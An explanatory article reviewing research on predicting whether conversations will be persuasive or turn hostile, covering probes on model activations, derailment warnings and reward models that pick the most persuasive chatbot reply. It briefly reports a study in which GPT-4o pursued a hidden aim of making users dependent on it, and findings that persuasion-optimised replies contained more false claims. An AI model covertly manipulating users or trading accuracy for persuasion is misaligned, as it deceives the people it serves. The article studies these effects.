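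Today's leading models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and may well forecast negotiations better. But greater capability doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, as *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also notes in reviewing earlier research. Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model can test it the same way GPT-4 was tested. About 250 finished negotiations of the right kind should be enough to estimate the two rescaling numbers, and a separate set can then show whether the corrected forecasts are better than the average.

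## Predicting whether someone will be persuaded

Persuasion is harder to observe than the outcome of a negotiation, because people can change their minds without telling anyone. Studies of persuasion therefore predict visible signs of it, mainly the donations in PersuasionForGood and the deltas that ChangeMyView posters award to arguments that changed their view.

### Two arguments to the same person

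Tan and colleagues tested whether a model could pick which argument in each of their matched pairs had won a delta. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In one example, the poster thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger listed three problems, including who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The challenger who won the delta asked the poster to imagine one driver going 35 and another who wants to go 65 in the same lane, and argued that speed limits let everyone know what to expect.

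Picking the longer of the two opening replies would be right about 60% of the time. Winning replies also had more links, more hedges such as "it could be the case", and calmer language. Some of these differences may only reflect length, since a longer reply has more of almost everything. When the longer reply in each pair was cut to the length of the shorter one, links and calm language still predicted success, but hedges no longer did.

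The best clue was how much the reply's vocabulary overlapped with the original post:

overlap = |A ∩ O| / |A|

where A is the set of words in the reply and O is the set of words in the post. If a reply uses 80 different words and 20 of them also appear in the post, the overlap is 25%. Winning replies had less overlap in content words, such as "speed" or "court", but more in very common words, such as "the". Perhaps they introduced new ideas while matching the poster's style.

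Tan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 3,456 pairs and tested it once on 807 pairs from later months. Using only the overlap measures, it picked the winning opening reply 65.1% of the time, against a baseline of 59.6%. The overlap measures did almost as well when both replies were the same length.

### How open the poster is

Before anyone replies, a forecaster has only the original post. Tan and colleagues tested whether the post shows how open its author is to changing their mind, using posts that attracted at least ten challengers. When people saw two posts and had to pick the one whose author had changed their mind, they did no better than chance.

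The researchers' model had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.54. If we pick one poster who changed their mind and one who didn't, the model gives the first a higher score 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Posters who changed their minds tended to write "I" more and "we" less. They also used calmer language and fewer absolute words such as "nothing". With more than 10,000 posts, researchers can detect such differences even when they are too small to help much with prediction.

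### What language models add

Newer language models have not clearly improved on these results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies, showing them one reply at a time and asking whether it would change the poster's view. When the models played the part of the poster, they were right about 54% to 59% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. The scores aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' because the pairs were different and the models judged each reply separately.

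The models also gave different answers depending on whether they played the poster or an outside observer. As the poster, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the winning replies and 75% of the losing ones. As an observer, it accepted 24% of the winning replies and 17% of the losing ones. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same in both roles. As observers, the role closest to forecasting, all eight models leaned towards "not persuaded".

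Chen and colleagues found one possible reason for the low accuracy. People were more often persuaded by replies whose wording differed from the original post's, as in the 2016 study, while the models tended to predict that replies with similar wording would persuade.

Predictions would be less useful on the forum itself, where deltas are rarer. Half of the replies in these tests had won one, but *ARGUS* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of comments did in a sample of ChangeMyView discussions. At that rate, if Gemini's error rates as an observer stayed the same, only about 3% of the replies it picked would win a delta.

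### Ratings and a random forest

*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher accuracy when language models rated replies instead of predicting the outcome directly. Each model read a post and two replies, one of which had won a delta. It rated both replies from one to five on eight qualities, such as how interesting, truthful and shareable they were.

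The researchers also estimated each reply's effect on belief, using data from earlier experiments in which people had rated messages and reported how much their beliefs changed. They gave this estimate and the ratings to a random forest of 300 decision trees, which classified each reply as successful or not.

| Model | Picking the more persuasive reply directly | Ratings and random forest |
|---|---|---|
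| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemma2 9B | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 72.6% |

A simple model based on word counts scored 56.5%. The random forests relied most on ratings such as how influential, interesting or shareable a reply was, and very little on truthfulness. Hoang and colleagues suggest that replies on ChangeMyView may not vary much in accuracy.

The 82.3% may be inflated. The models rated both replies in the same prompt, and Hoang and colleagues don't mention shuffling their order. If the winning reply always came first, any tendency to rate the first reply differently from the second would help the random forest pick the winner, even if the ratings didn't measure persuasiveness.

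In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) found that models shown two arguments together tended to prefer the second, regardless of its content. When the models scored each argument separately, without seeing the original post, they picked the winner only 54% to 57% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 55.5% of the time. Guiding the models through six persuasion strategies improved their predictions. Repeating the random-forest study with one reply per prompt would be the best way to check its result.

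### What calibration adds

Picking the better of two finished arguments isn't the same as forecasting an unfinished discussion. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, came closer to real forecasting by cutting off ChangeMyView discussions at a random point. They asked two Llama 3.1 models to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their opinion, and converted the answer k into a probability:

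p = (k − 1) / 9

An answer of 7 therefore becomes 67%. The researchers then rescaled the forecasts using a small number of discussions with known outcomes.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Skill score before | Skill score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 | −22.2% | −2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 | −35.0% | −3.0% |

Before rescaling, both models did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Rescaling fixed most of this, but the forecasts were still slightly worse than always predicting the average rate of deltas.

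The Llama models' forecasts apparently contained little information about which conversations would end in the outcome, unlike GPT-4's forecasts in Sicilia and colleagues' study. Rescaling the Llama forecasts can't add that information.

The 70B model's F1 score rose from 55.5% to 77.6%, which is probably about what a forecaster would get by always predicting a delta. Such a forecaster would have an F1 of about 78% if about 64% of the test discussions ended in a delta, as the Brier scores suggest.

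Freeborn and colleagues also had language models label which of ten persuasion strategies each reply used. They then predicted deltas in three ways, using the strategies alone, the strategies and Llama's probability, and both with each strategy's effect allowed to depend on that probability. The third way predicted best. Concessions and empathy were associated with more deltas, while changing the subject and challenging the poster's assumptions were associated with fewer.

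They report that adding strategies markedly improved the predictions, but they don't give a Brier score for the combined models, so we can't tell whether those models beat the average. The results also don't show that challengers should concede more, because challengers may be more willing to concede points to a poster who already seems open to persuasion.

### Donations

The persuader's choice of strategy seems to be a weak predictor of whether someone will donate. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three language models label all 10,600 persuader messages in the PersuasionForGood dataset using a set of 41 strategies. Broad categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated. The donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower when persuaders tried to make people feel guilty.

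The other person's mood and interest better predicted whether they donated. But someone who has just agreed to give money will usually sound interested, so this doesn't necessarily mean anyone could have predicted the donation in advance.

In their original analysis, Wang and colleagues found that explaining how to donate was significantly associated with donations, while logical and emotional appeals weren't. Here too, people may already have been willing to donate before they were told how.

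### Reading the outcome from a model's activations

When a language model reads a conversation, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tested whether these activations contain information about whether someone will be persuaded. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It worked as follows:

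1. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote conversations in which one character tried to persuade another. In one, a teacher wanted a principal to adopt a new teaching method. The instructions specified in advance whether the attempt would succeed. About 100 conversations ended in success and 100 in failure.
2. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, read these conversations. The researchers recorded its activations at one of its later layers.
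3. They trained the probe to tell successful conversations from unsuccessful ones using only those activations. Llama itself didn't change.
4. To test the probe, they gave Llama new conversations and had the probe estimate the probability of persuasion after each turn.

With two possible outcomes, the probe's formula amounts to

P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations and w gives each number in it a weight. Training sets the weights and the constant b. The probability is 50% when w·h + b is zero, and rises towards 100% as this sum increases.

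An activation at one layer consists of a few thousand numbers, so a probe trained on only about 200 examples could fit them well by chance. Its performance on new conversations therefore matters more than its fit to the training data.

The researchers tested the probe on 401 conversations from PersuasionForGood and 186 from DailyPersuasion, a dataset of conversations between AI agents. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unsuccessful conversations in both tests because the researchers wanted more examples of failure. Differences between human and AI writing might therefore have improved the probe's results somewhat.

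### Why the best moment differs

On the human conversations, the probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, around the middle. On the synthetic ones, it did poorly until close to the end, then separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-to-last turn.

The difference comes from when people and AI characters make their decisions. In PersuasionForGood, people often say around the middle of the conversation whether they will donate. But the experiment required at least ten turns from each person, so they go on to discuss how the payment works, thank each other and say goodbye. In DailyPersuasion, the character being persuaded usually raises objections until the last turn or two and then gives in.

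Seeing more of a conversation sometimes made the probe's forecast worse. In one human conversation, the person being persuaded said "I just can't see doing that" and later explained that they chose their own charities. The probe's estimate dropped sharply at the refusal. Then the persuader wished them a good day, they answered "Ok, you too!", and the estimate rose again.

The probe had apparently learned to associate a friendly tone with persuasion. This would have worked fairly well on its training data, where the final turn of a successful conversation tended to be positive. But in real conversations, people also say friendly goodbyes after refusing.

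### Foresight or recognition

Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe was most accurate at the points where people typically announced their decisions, so much of its success must come from detecting that someone had already agreed or refused. It could also classify individual remarks from DailyPersuasion as persuaded or not with 91% accuracy, without access to the rest of the conversation.

A system can seem to predict people's decisions when it is only recognizing decisions they have already stated. For example, suppose that after twelve turns, 60 out of 100 people have said whether they will donate. A system that understands those 60 answers and guesses at random for the other 40 will be right about 80% of the time.

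Predicting early in a conversation whether someone will be persuaded is hard because people's early comments can be misleading. One person in the PersuasionForGood dataset called the charity a good cause and described its work as "awesome", then offered $0 because they didn't trust non-profits. Another complained about charity bosses' salaries and the low pay for the task, then gave 50 cents. A forecaster that relied on tone would probably have got both wrong.

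Some of the probe study's results might reflect real foresight. The researchers trained other probes to estimate personality, and found that signs of low agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who didn't donate, with few false alarms. But some people refuse that early, including one in the study's examples who refused at turn 4. The cutoffs also came from patterns the researchers noticed in conversations from the same dataset, so a test on new data would be more convincing.

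The simplest way to test a model's foresight is to cut off each transcript before the person first reveals a decision. A better test would ask people about their beliefs throughout the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. After each message from GPT-5, they asked participants how much they agreed with a claim.

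About half of the 84 people analysed hardly changed their beliefs. The others changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. With data like these, researchers could compare a forecast made after the second message with how the person's belief changed afterwards. A forecast that only reflected the early change would do poorly, because the next change was often in the opposite direction.

Measuring beliefs only before and after a conversation still provides more information than the change in belief alone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) took both measurements for 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it.

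Language models' predictions of how much people's beliefs changed had a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes. The predictions would therefore explain about 9% to 25% of the variance, after correcting for the models' tendency to predict changes that were too large or too small. But prompts from four earlier studies of persuasion and manipulation, including Jaipersaud and colleagues', did not track these changes. This suggests that a system can recognise persuasive tactics without being able to predict whether they worked.

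### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract information about persuasion from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information to decide what to write. Llama has to represent words such as "no" and "happy" to understand a conversation, and the probe may rely on a combination of these representations that predicts persuasion but plays no role in Llama's behaviour.

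Llama could also use some of this information when asked to judge whether someone had been persuaded. Its accuracy peaked at about the same turns as the probe's. But this doesn't show that Llama uses such judgments to choose persuasive replies.

The experiment couldn't have shown such a use, because Llama only read conversations between other speakers. The researchers suggest running probes on models while they talk to people, which could reveal when a chatbot has information about a user's likely decision. To find out whether the chatbot uses that information, they would also need to change the relevant activations during the conversation and see whether its replies become more or less persuasive.

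## What happens when people see the forecast

Nearly all the forecasts discussed so far were made after the conversations had ended, so they couldn't affect the outcome. A few researchers and at least one company have shown people derailment forecasts early enough to act on them. Their results provide a little evidence about how people respond to a warning, but almost none about whether fewer conversations derail.

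### Warning people as they write

Chang and colleagues built the ConvoWizard extension on CRAFT, the 2019 forecaster, and ran their study with ChangeMyView's moderators. When a user pressed "reply", the extension showed a warning if CRAFT's risk estimate for the conversation was above 55%. While the user typed, it sent the draft to CRAFT every five seconds and showed whether posting it would raise or lower the risk. The background turned redder as the risk rose and greener as it fell. The messages mentioned only "tension" and gave no instructions on what to post.

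The tool ran continuously for the first month, and 47 users then filled in a survey. About 77% found it at least somewhat useful, and 54% said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. The study had no control group, and people who volunteer for a study of civility are probably more careful than most.

In the same survey, 62% said false positives were a common problem, and 34% said missed warnings were. The 62% counts users who often disagreed with the tool's warnings, so it isn't a false positive rate. But the complaint is consistent with Tran and colleagues' benchmark, where CRAFT raised an alert in more than half of the calm conversations. One user wrote that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension".

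The randomised experiment that followed lasted two months, and 14 users finished it. When a user first replied under a post, the software randomly showed or hid its feedback there, but calculated the risk either way. The researchers then matched each reply written with feedback to one that the same person wrote without it, at a similar level of risk, which gave them 334 pairs.

| Measure | Conversation | Feedback hidden | Feedback shown |
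|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | Tense | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| | Calm | 124 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Replies in a formal style | Tense | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| | Calm | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | Tense | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| | Calm | 11.6% | 14.3% |

Only the differences in tense conversations were statistically significant, and Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were responding to the warnings. Drafting time is less convincing evidence of this, because it rose almost as much in calm conversations (7%) as in tense ones (9%). The tool could also warn about a draft in a calm conversation, which may be why people slowed down there too. The change in formality is better evidence, since it appeared only in tense conversations.

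The drafts are harder to judge. In tense conversations, time spent writing had almost no correlation with CRAFT's risk score, either with feedback (−0.06) or without it (+0.05). Users who got feedback could also see the score the researchers used to judge their drafts. One "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange", and another avoided the word "you". Edits like these lower the score whether or not the other person would find the reply friendlier.

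Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether the conversations later derailed. They leave that, and the effect on how persuasive the replies were, to larger studies.

### Moderators and neighbours

A forecast can be shown to a moderator instead of the people arguing. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and let them try a tool that ranked live talk-page discussions by CRAFT's risk estimate. Arrows showed whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the risk. Five of the nine said the scores and arrows would help them find discussions worth watching. One administrator would trust such a tool to flag a heated discussion, but not to decide whom to block.

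These were opinions given after a short trial without a control group. The researchers didn't track what the administrators did later or how the discussions ended.

The administrators' experience suggests that acting on a forecast could help or backfire. They already step into discussions that seem to be heading for trouble, perhaps with a neutral summary of the dispute or a reminder of the rules, and some said this often worked. Another had largely stopped because editors assume that an administrator who steps in early is preparing to punish them.

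In May 2022, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, announced a feature called the Constructive Conversations Reminder (Nextdoor, 2022). Cathleen Li published a post about it on the company's engineering blog the same day (Li, 2022). A model reads a whole comment thread, and if the thread seems likely to become heated, a pop-up offers tips on tone before the user writes anything. Later papers, including Kim and colleagues' work on deferral, cite Li's post as an example of forecasting in a real product. Nextdoor had begun rolling out the feature in the United States, but the announcement gives no figures for its effect and mentions no control group.

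The announcement says that people edited or withheld their comments more than 34% of the time after seeing a reminder, but that figure comes from two older features, which react to offensive language in a draft and don't forecast anything. For one of them, the Kindness Reminder, Nextdoor reported that one in five people pressed "edit", which led to 20% fewer negative comments. Since one in five is also 20%, the company may have counted every edit as a negative comment avoided. Engadget's *Nextdoor is trying to prevent neighbors from arguing about the midterms* reports that the company later planned to show reminders in election arguments when it either detected or predicted harmful language.

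| Study | Who saw the forecasts | Evidence about behaviour | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, survey | 47 ChangeMyView users | Reported | No |
| Chang and colleagues, experiment | 14 ChangeMyView users | Measured, for drafts only | Yes, randomised |
| Schluger and colleagues | 9 Wikipedia administrators | Reported | No |
| Nextdoor's predictive reminder | Nextdoor users in the US | None in the announcement | None mentioned |

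### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

A warning about a personal attack is meant to prevent the attack. If someone sees the warning, softens their reply and the argument ends peacefully, the warning has worked. But the log records an alert with no attack, so the warning counts as a false positive.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 conversations a 70% chance of derailing into an attack, so 70 would derail without intervention. All 70 still derail if people ignore the warnings, but only 42 do if the warnings prevent 28 of the attacks.

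| | People ignore the warnings | Warnings prevent 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 70 | 42 |
| Apparent false positives | 30 | 58 |
| Precision | 70% | 42% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Useless warnings, which people ignore, score better on every measure of accuracy than warnings people act on. A company that compared two versions of its tool by accuracy would therefore keep the version whose warnings people ignore.

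The problem gets worse when developers retrain the forecaster on its own log. The new version learns that conversations like these derail 42% of the time, which is the rate when people are warned. If the alert threshold is 60%, it stops raising alerts, and the derailment rate returns to 70%. Retraining on those conversations brings the warnings back. The system has no fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, because any forecast above 60% leads to a rate of 42% and any lower one leads to a rate of 70%.

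Human forecasts can contaminate labels in the same way. Wikipedia administrators step in when they expect trouble, so some of the talk-page conversations in Conversations Gone Awry may have stayed calm only because an administrator saw an attack coming. A forecaster trained on these conversations would learn that the early signs of an attack were harmless.

Other alerts count as mistakes because the label covers only one kind of bad ending. One administrator in Schluger and colleagues' study looked at a discussion that CRAFT had rated as risky and expected the angry editor to quit rather than attack anyone. Wikipedia has trouble keeping editors, so that would be a loss, but the conversation would still count as calm and the alert as a false alarm.

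### When people fit their choices to a prediction

People can also change their behaviour to match a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. They read that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B if it expected them to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

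Participants' choices could not change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more. Yet many people gave up the extra dollar, as if the AI already knew what they would do. In the control conditions, a random device filled Box B. Another experiment used everyday scenarios. In one, a job seeker had to decide whether to turn down an interview because another employer's AI might have predicted that they would accept it.

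| Experiment | People | Gave up the sure gain, control | Gave it up, AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 200 | 26% | 41% |
| Boxes, AI described but no chat | 601 in total, with the next row | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Boxes, after a chat with an AI | | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Everyday scenarios | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the experiments with boxes, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). That would raise the share of people giving it up from 15% to about 38%. The effect isn't specific to AI, since a prediction by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect in the everyday scenarios, at 36.6%, than an AI prediction did.

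No AI had predicted anything, so the effect came entirely from what people believed. But belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain it. If someone treats their own choice as a clue to what is in Box B, and thinks the AI is right with probability a, they expect 3a dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B is therefore the better bet when a is above two-thirds. On average, participants thought the AI would be right about 62% or 63% of the time, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box and those who took both also gave similar estimates.

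In the final experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For each person, the AI predicted the same choice every time, one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Most of this increase has a simpler explanation. It came from people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had an obvious reason to switch, whether or not they had faith in AI. More surprisingly, the share who took only Box B hardly changed in the other half of the experiment, where Box B always held $3 and taking both boxes would have earned them $4.

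These participants always chose before they saw the prediction, and nobody was arguing with them, so the experiments don't show how people in a conversation would react to a visible forecast. ConvoWizard's users seem to have become slightly more careful. But someone who reads that an argument is likely to turn nasty could instead conclude that the other person is about to attack, and attack first.

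### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can stay accurate while it does harm if people's reactions make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have less time left. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

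With some made-up numbers, and equally many patients of each kind, the result could look like this:

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, improves because more patients with fast-growing tumours die, which widens the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would think the new policy was going well.

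Van Amsterdam and colleagues found such cases in simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also describe the opposite case, which is the medical version of a successful warning. If doctors start giving a previously unused treatment to high-risk patients who benefit from it, the AUC falls.

Calibration can also mislead people about whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If the model's forecast for a group is 50%, and that is correct both before and after, the group's outcomes haven't changed. To tell whether a model helped, one also has to know how doctors treated patients before they had it and what they changed because of it.

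The same logic applies when a moderator locks threads that a forecaster flags as hopeless. Suppose the forecaster predicts that 100 threads won't end on good terms, but 30 of them would have if the moderator had left them open. Once the moderator locks all 100, none of them can, so all 100 predictions look correct in the log, when only 70 would have been correct otherwise. The 30 lost reconciliations aren't recorded anywhere.

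If the forecaster had predicted personal attacks instead, the same 100 locks would make it look worthless, because nobody can post an attack in a locked thread. The locks would do the same good and harm in both cases.

Locking a thread can help determine how it is labeled in a later dataset. The GitHub dataset was built mostly from locked threads. If moderators started locking threads because of a forecast, those threads would become candidates for the next dataset built this way. Checking each one for a toxic comment would remove only some of them.

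Wikipedia administrators may impose sanctions only after an actual offence, so they can't sanction someone because of a forecast alone. But a forecast could still affect which discussions they help. An administrator with little time might mediate only in discussions with good prospects, even if mediation would have made the most difference in the others. Schluger and colleagues also worry that intervening because of a false positive could shut down a civil discussion.

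### Measuring what a forecast does

The most direct way to measure a forecast's influence is to withhold it at random. The system makes a forecast for every conversation and records it, and chance decides whether anyone sees it. The effect of showing the forecast is then

P(attack | do(show)) − P(attack | do(hide))

The conversations with hidden forecasts also give a fair test of the forecaster's accuracy and clean labels for retraining, because nobody in them reacted to a forecast.

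The ConvoWizard study used this method, but with far too few conversations to detect an effect on attacks. Suppose 10% of flagged conversations derail without a warning and 8% derail with one. The 10% is roughly the rate to expect among conversations flagged by Gemma2 on a forum where 5% of all conversations derail. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 flagged conversations in each group. ConvoWizard had 334 pairs, which included calm conversations as well as tense ones.

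Such a study should also randomise whole conversations rather than individual users. If one person sees a warning and writes a gentler reply, the other person benefits too, even with their own warning switched off. Counting the second person in the control group would make the warning look less effective than it is.

Some platforms won't want to withhold warnings or vary them at random. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, therefore studied when ordinary logs are enough. They want to know the average outcome Y for a case x if someone imposes the forecast ŷ:

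M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

Here x would be the conversation so far, and Y would be 1 if it derails and 0 if it doesn't. The difficulty is that a forecaster normally gives the same conversation the same forecast every time. If every sarcastic exchange gets 70%, the logs contain no sarcastic exchange that got 20%, so they can't separate the effect of the sarcasm from the effect of the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can't be recovered from such logs in general. They then give three conditions under which it can:

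- The forecasts vary at random, for instance because the system adds noise to protect privacy. The logs then reveal the effect of any forecast that a conversation of that kind had some chance of getting.
- The forecaster is more complex than the direct link between the case and the outcome, and the forecast's effect simply adds to that link. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ and the forecast is ŷ = γx² + ξx. Putting the second formula into the first gives (α + βξ)x + βγx². Only the forecast can have produced the curved part, so dividing the number in front of x² by γ gives β, the effect of the forecast.
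- The forecasts come in steps, as alerts do. Tension rises gradually, but an alert is either on or off. If conversations just above the threshold derail much less often than those just below it, the alert is the likely reason.

Comparing conversations on either side of a threshold suits derailment alerts best, but the result applies only to borderline conversations unless the alert has the same effect on all conversations. The complexity condition is hard to defend here because the way an argument leads to an attack is probably no simpler than the model that forecasts it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census data with simulated reactions, so it is still unclear how well they work with real people.

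All three methods require the platform to record its forecasts, which also matters when it replaces its forecaster. A model trained on outcomes from the old forecaster's time has learned how people behaved when they saw the old forecasts. If the effect of a forecast is linear with strength α, the switch adds

α² × (mean squared difference between old and new forecasts)

to the model's squared error. Suppose that showing people a risk 10 percentage points higher lowers the attack rate by 4 points, so α is −0.4, and that the new forecasts typically differ from the old ones by 30 points. The added error is 0.16 × 0.09, or about 0.014. For comparison, GPT-4's best forecasts in FortUne Dial beat the simple average by only about 0.019.

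## Using predicted reactions to choose what to say

Kim and colleagues' system scores simulated replies by their risk of leading to a personal attack, but uses the scores only to decide whether to delay an alert. A chatbot in the conversation could use the same forecaster to steer by scoring its own drafts and posting the one with the lowest risk. This would require a line or two of extra code and no change to the forecaster.

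A forecaster that scores replies by how much they will change a person is called a reward model. The best predicted outcome depends on who runs the system, and could be the lowest risk of a fight, the largest donation or the biggest change of opinion.

### How much there is to gain

A simple formula shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the drafts differ in how strongly they would affect the reader, and the standard deviation of those true effects is σ. The forecaster's predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects. If both follow a normal distribution, a draft whose prediction is z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, r × σ × z above average. The top-scoring draft is typically m standard deviations above average, so

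expected gain ≈ r × σ × m

The value of m depends only on the number of drafts. The last column of the table gives the gain in a made-up case where σ is 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale and r is 0.3.

| Drafts | m | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.98 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 points |

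Extra drafts soon stop helping much. Going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only 15%, while doubling r or σ doubles it.

The correlation r concerns different replies to the same person, so we can't infer much about it from a forecaster's overall accuracy. A forecaster might predict donations well because it identifies generous people. But a person is equally generous whichever draft the system sends, so this doesn't help the system choose between drafts, and r could be zero. The forecaster also has to predict the effect of a reply, which patterns in old transcripts can't establish on their own.

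Picking the highest-scoring draft also makes the chosen reply look better than it is, because it favours drafts that the forecaster overrates. If predicted scores correlate with true effects at r = 0.3, the best-scoring of 12 drafts will on average score 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, but its true effect will be only 0.49 standard deviations above the mean. Measuring how well the method works therefore requires testing the replies on people rather than relying on the forecaster's own scores.

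### Choosing replies that change political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest such test, three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person talked with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. In the treatment group, the models argued for the position over two to ten turns. Most people in the control group chatted about something unrelated, such as dogs or cats. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

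The researchers built their reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict, from each partial transcript, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to simulate the person's responses by predicting how the person would rate the conversation, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and what they would write next.

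At each turn, the system generated 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, or about a third. The 8B model's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

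The reward model may not have needed to be very accurate to achieve this. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so if the gains simply added up, each choice contributed about 0.33 points. Dividing by 1.63 gives an r × σ of about 0.2. For example, the replies' effects could have had a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of only 0.2 with the reward model's predictions. The calculation is rough because one good reply may make the next more or less effective, but it shows how a weak forecaster can have a noticeable effect when it chooses every message.

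Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations after which people agreed more than expected from their earlier opinions and backgrounds. This raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that people's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so many of the chosen conversations may have been no more persuasive than average.

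### Why frontier models gained less

The reward model helped the leading commercial models of the time much less. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' extensive training makes their replies more consistent. That would make σ smaller in the formula, which reduces the gain from choosing among 12 drafts even if the forecasts are perfect.

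The two experiments with these models gave different results, a change of −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third. The increase from 12 candidates to 20 is too small to explain the difference, but chance may explain it, because the second experiment's estimate was imprecise and its margin of error just about includes a gain of 0.8 points.

The method could probably do better with more varied drafts. In each conversation, the model followed one persuasion strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts, so the reward model only compared drafts that used the same strategy. The researchers therefore consider their result a likely lower bound.

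Information about the person helped only a little. In about half the conversations, the system had the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in the later experiments it also had details such as age, gender and party. The researchers tried supplying this in the prompt, in fine-tuning and to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. This suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways, at least on political issues, so knowing who they are doesn't improve r much.

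### More claims, and more false ones

With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points. The reward model's training targets did not include accuracy, so it was not trained to score a true claim above an equally persuasive false one.

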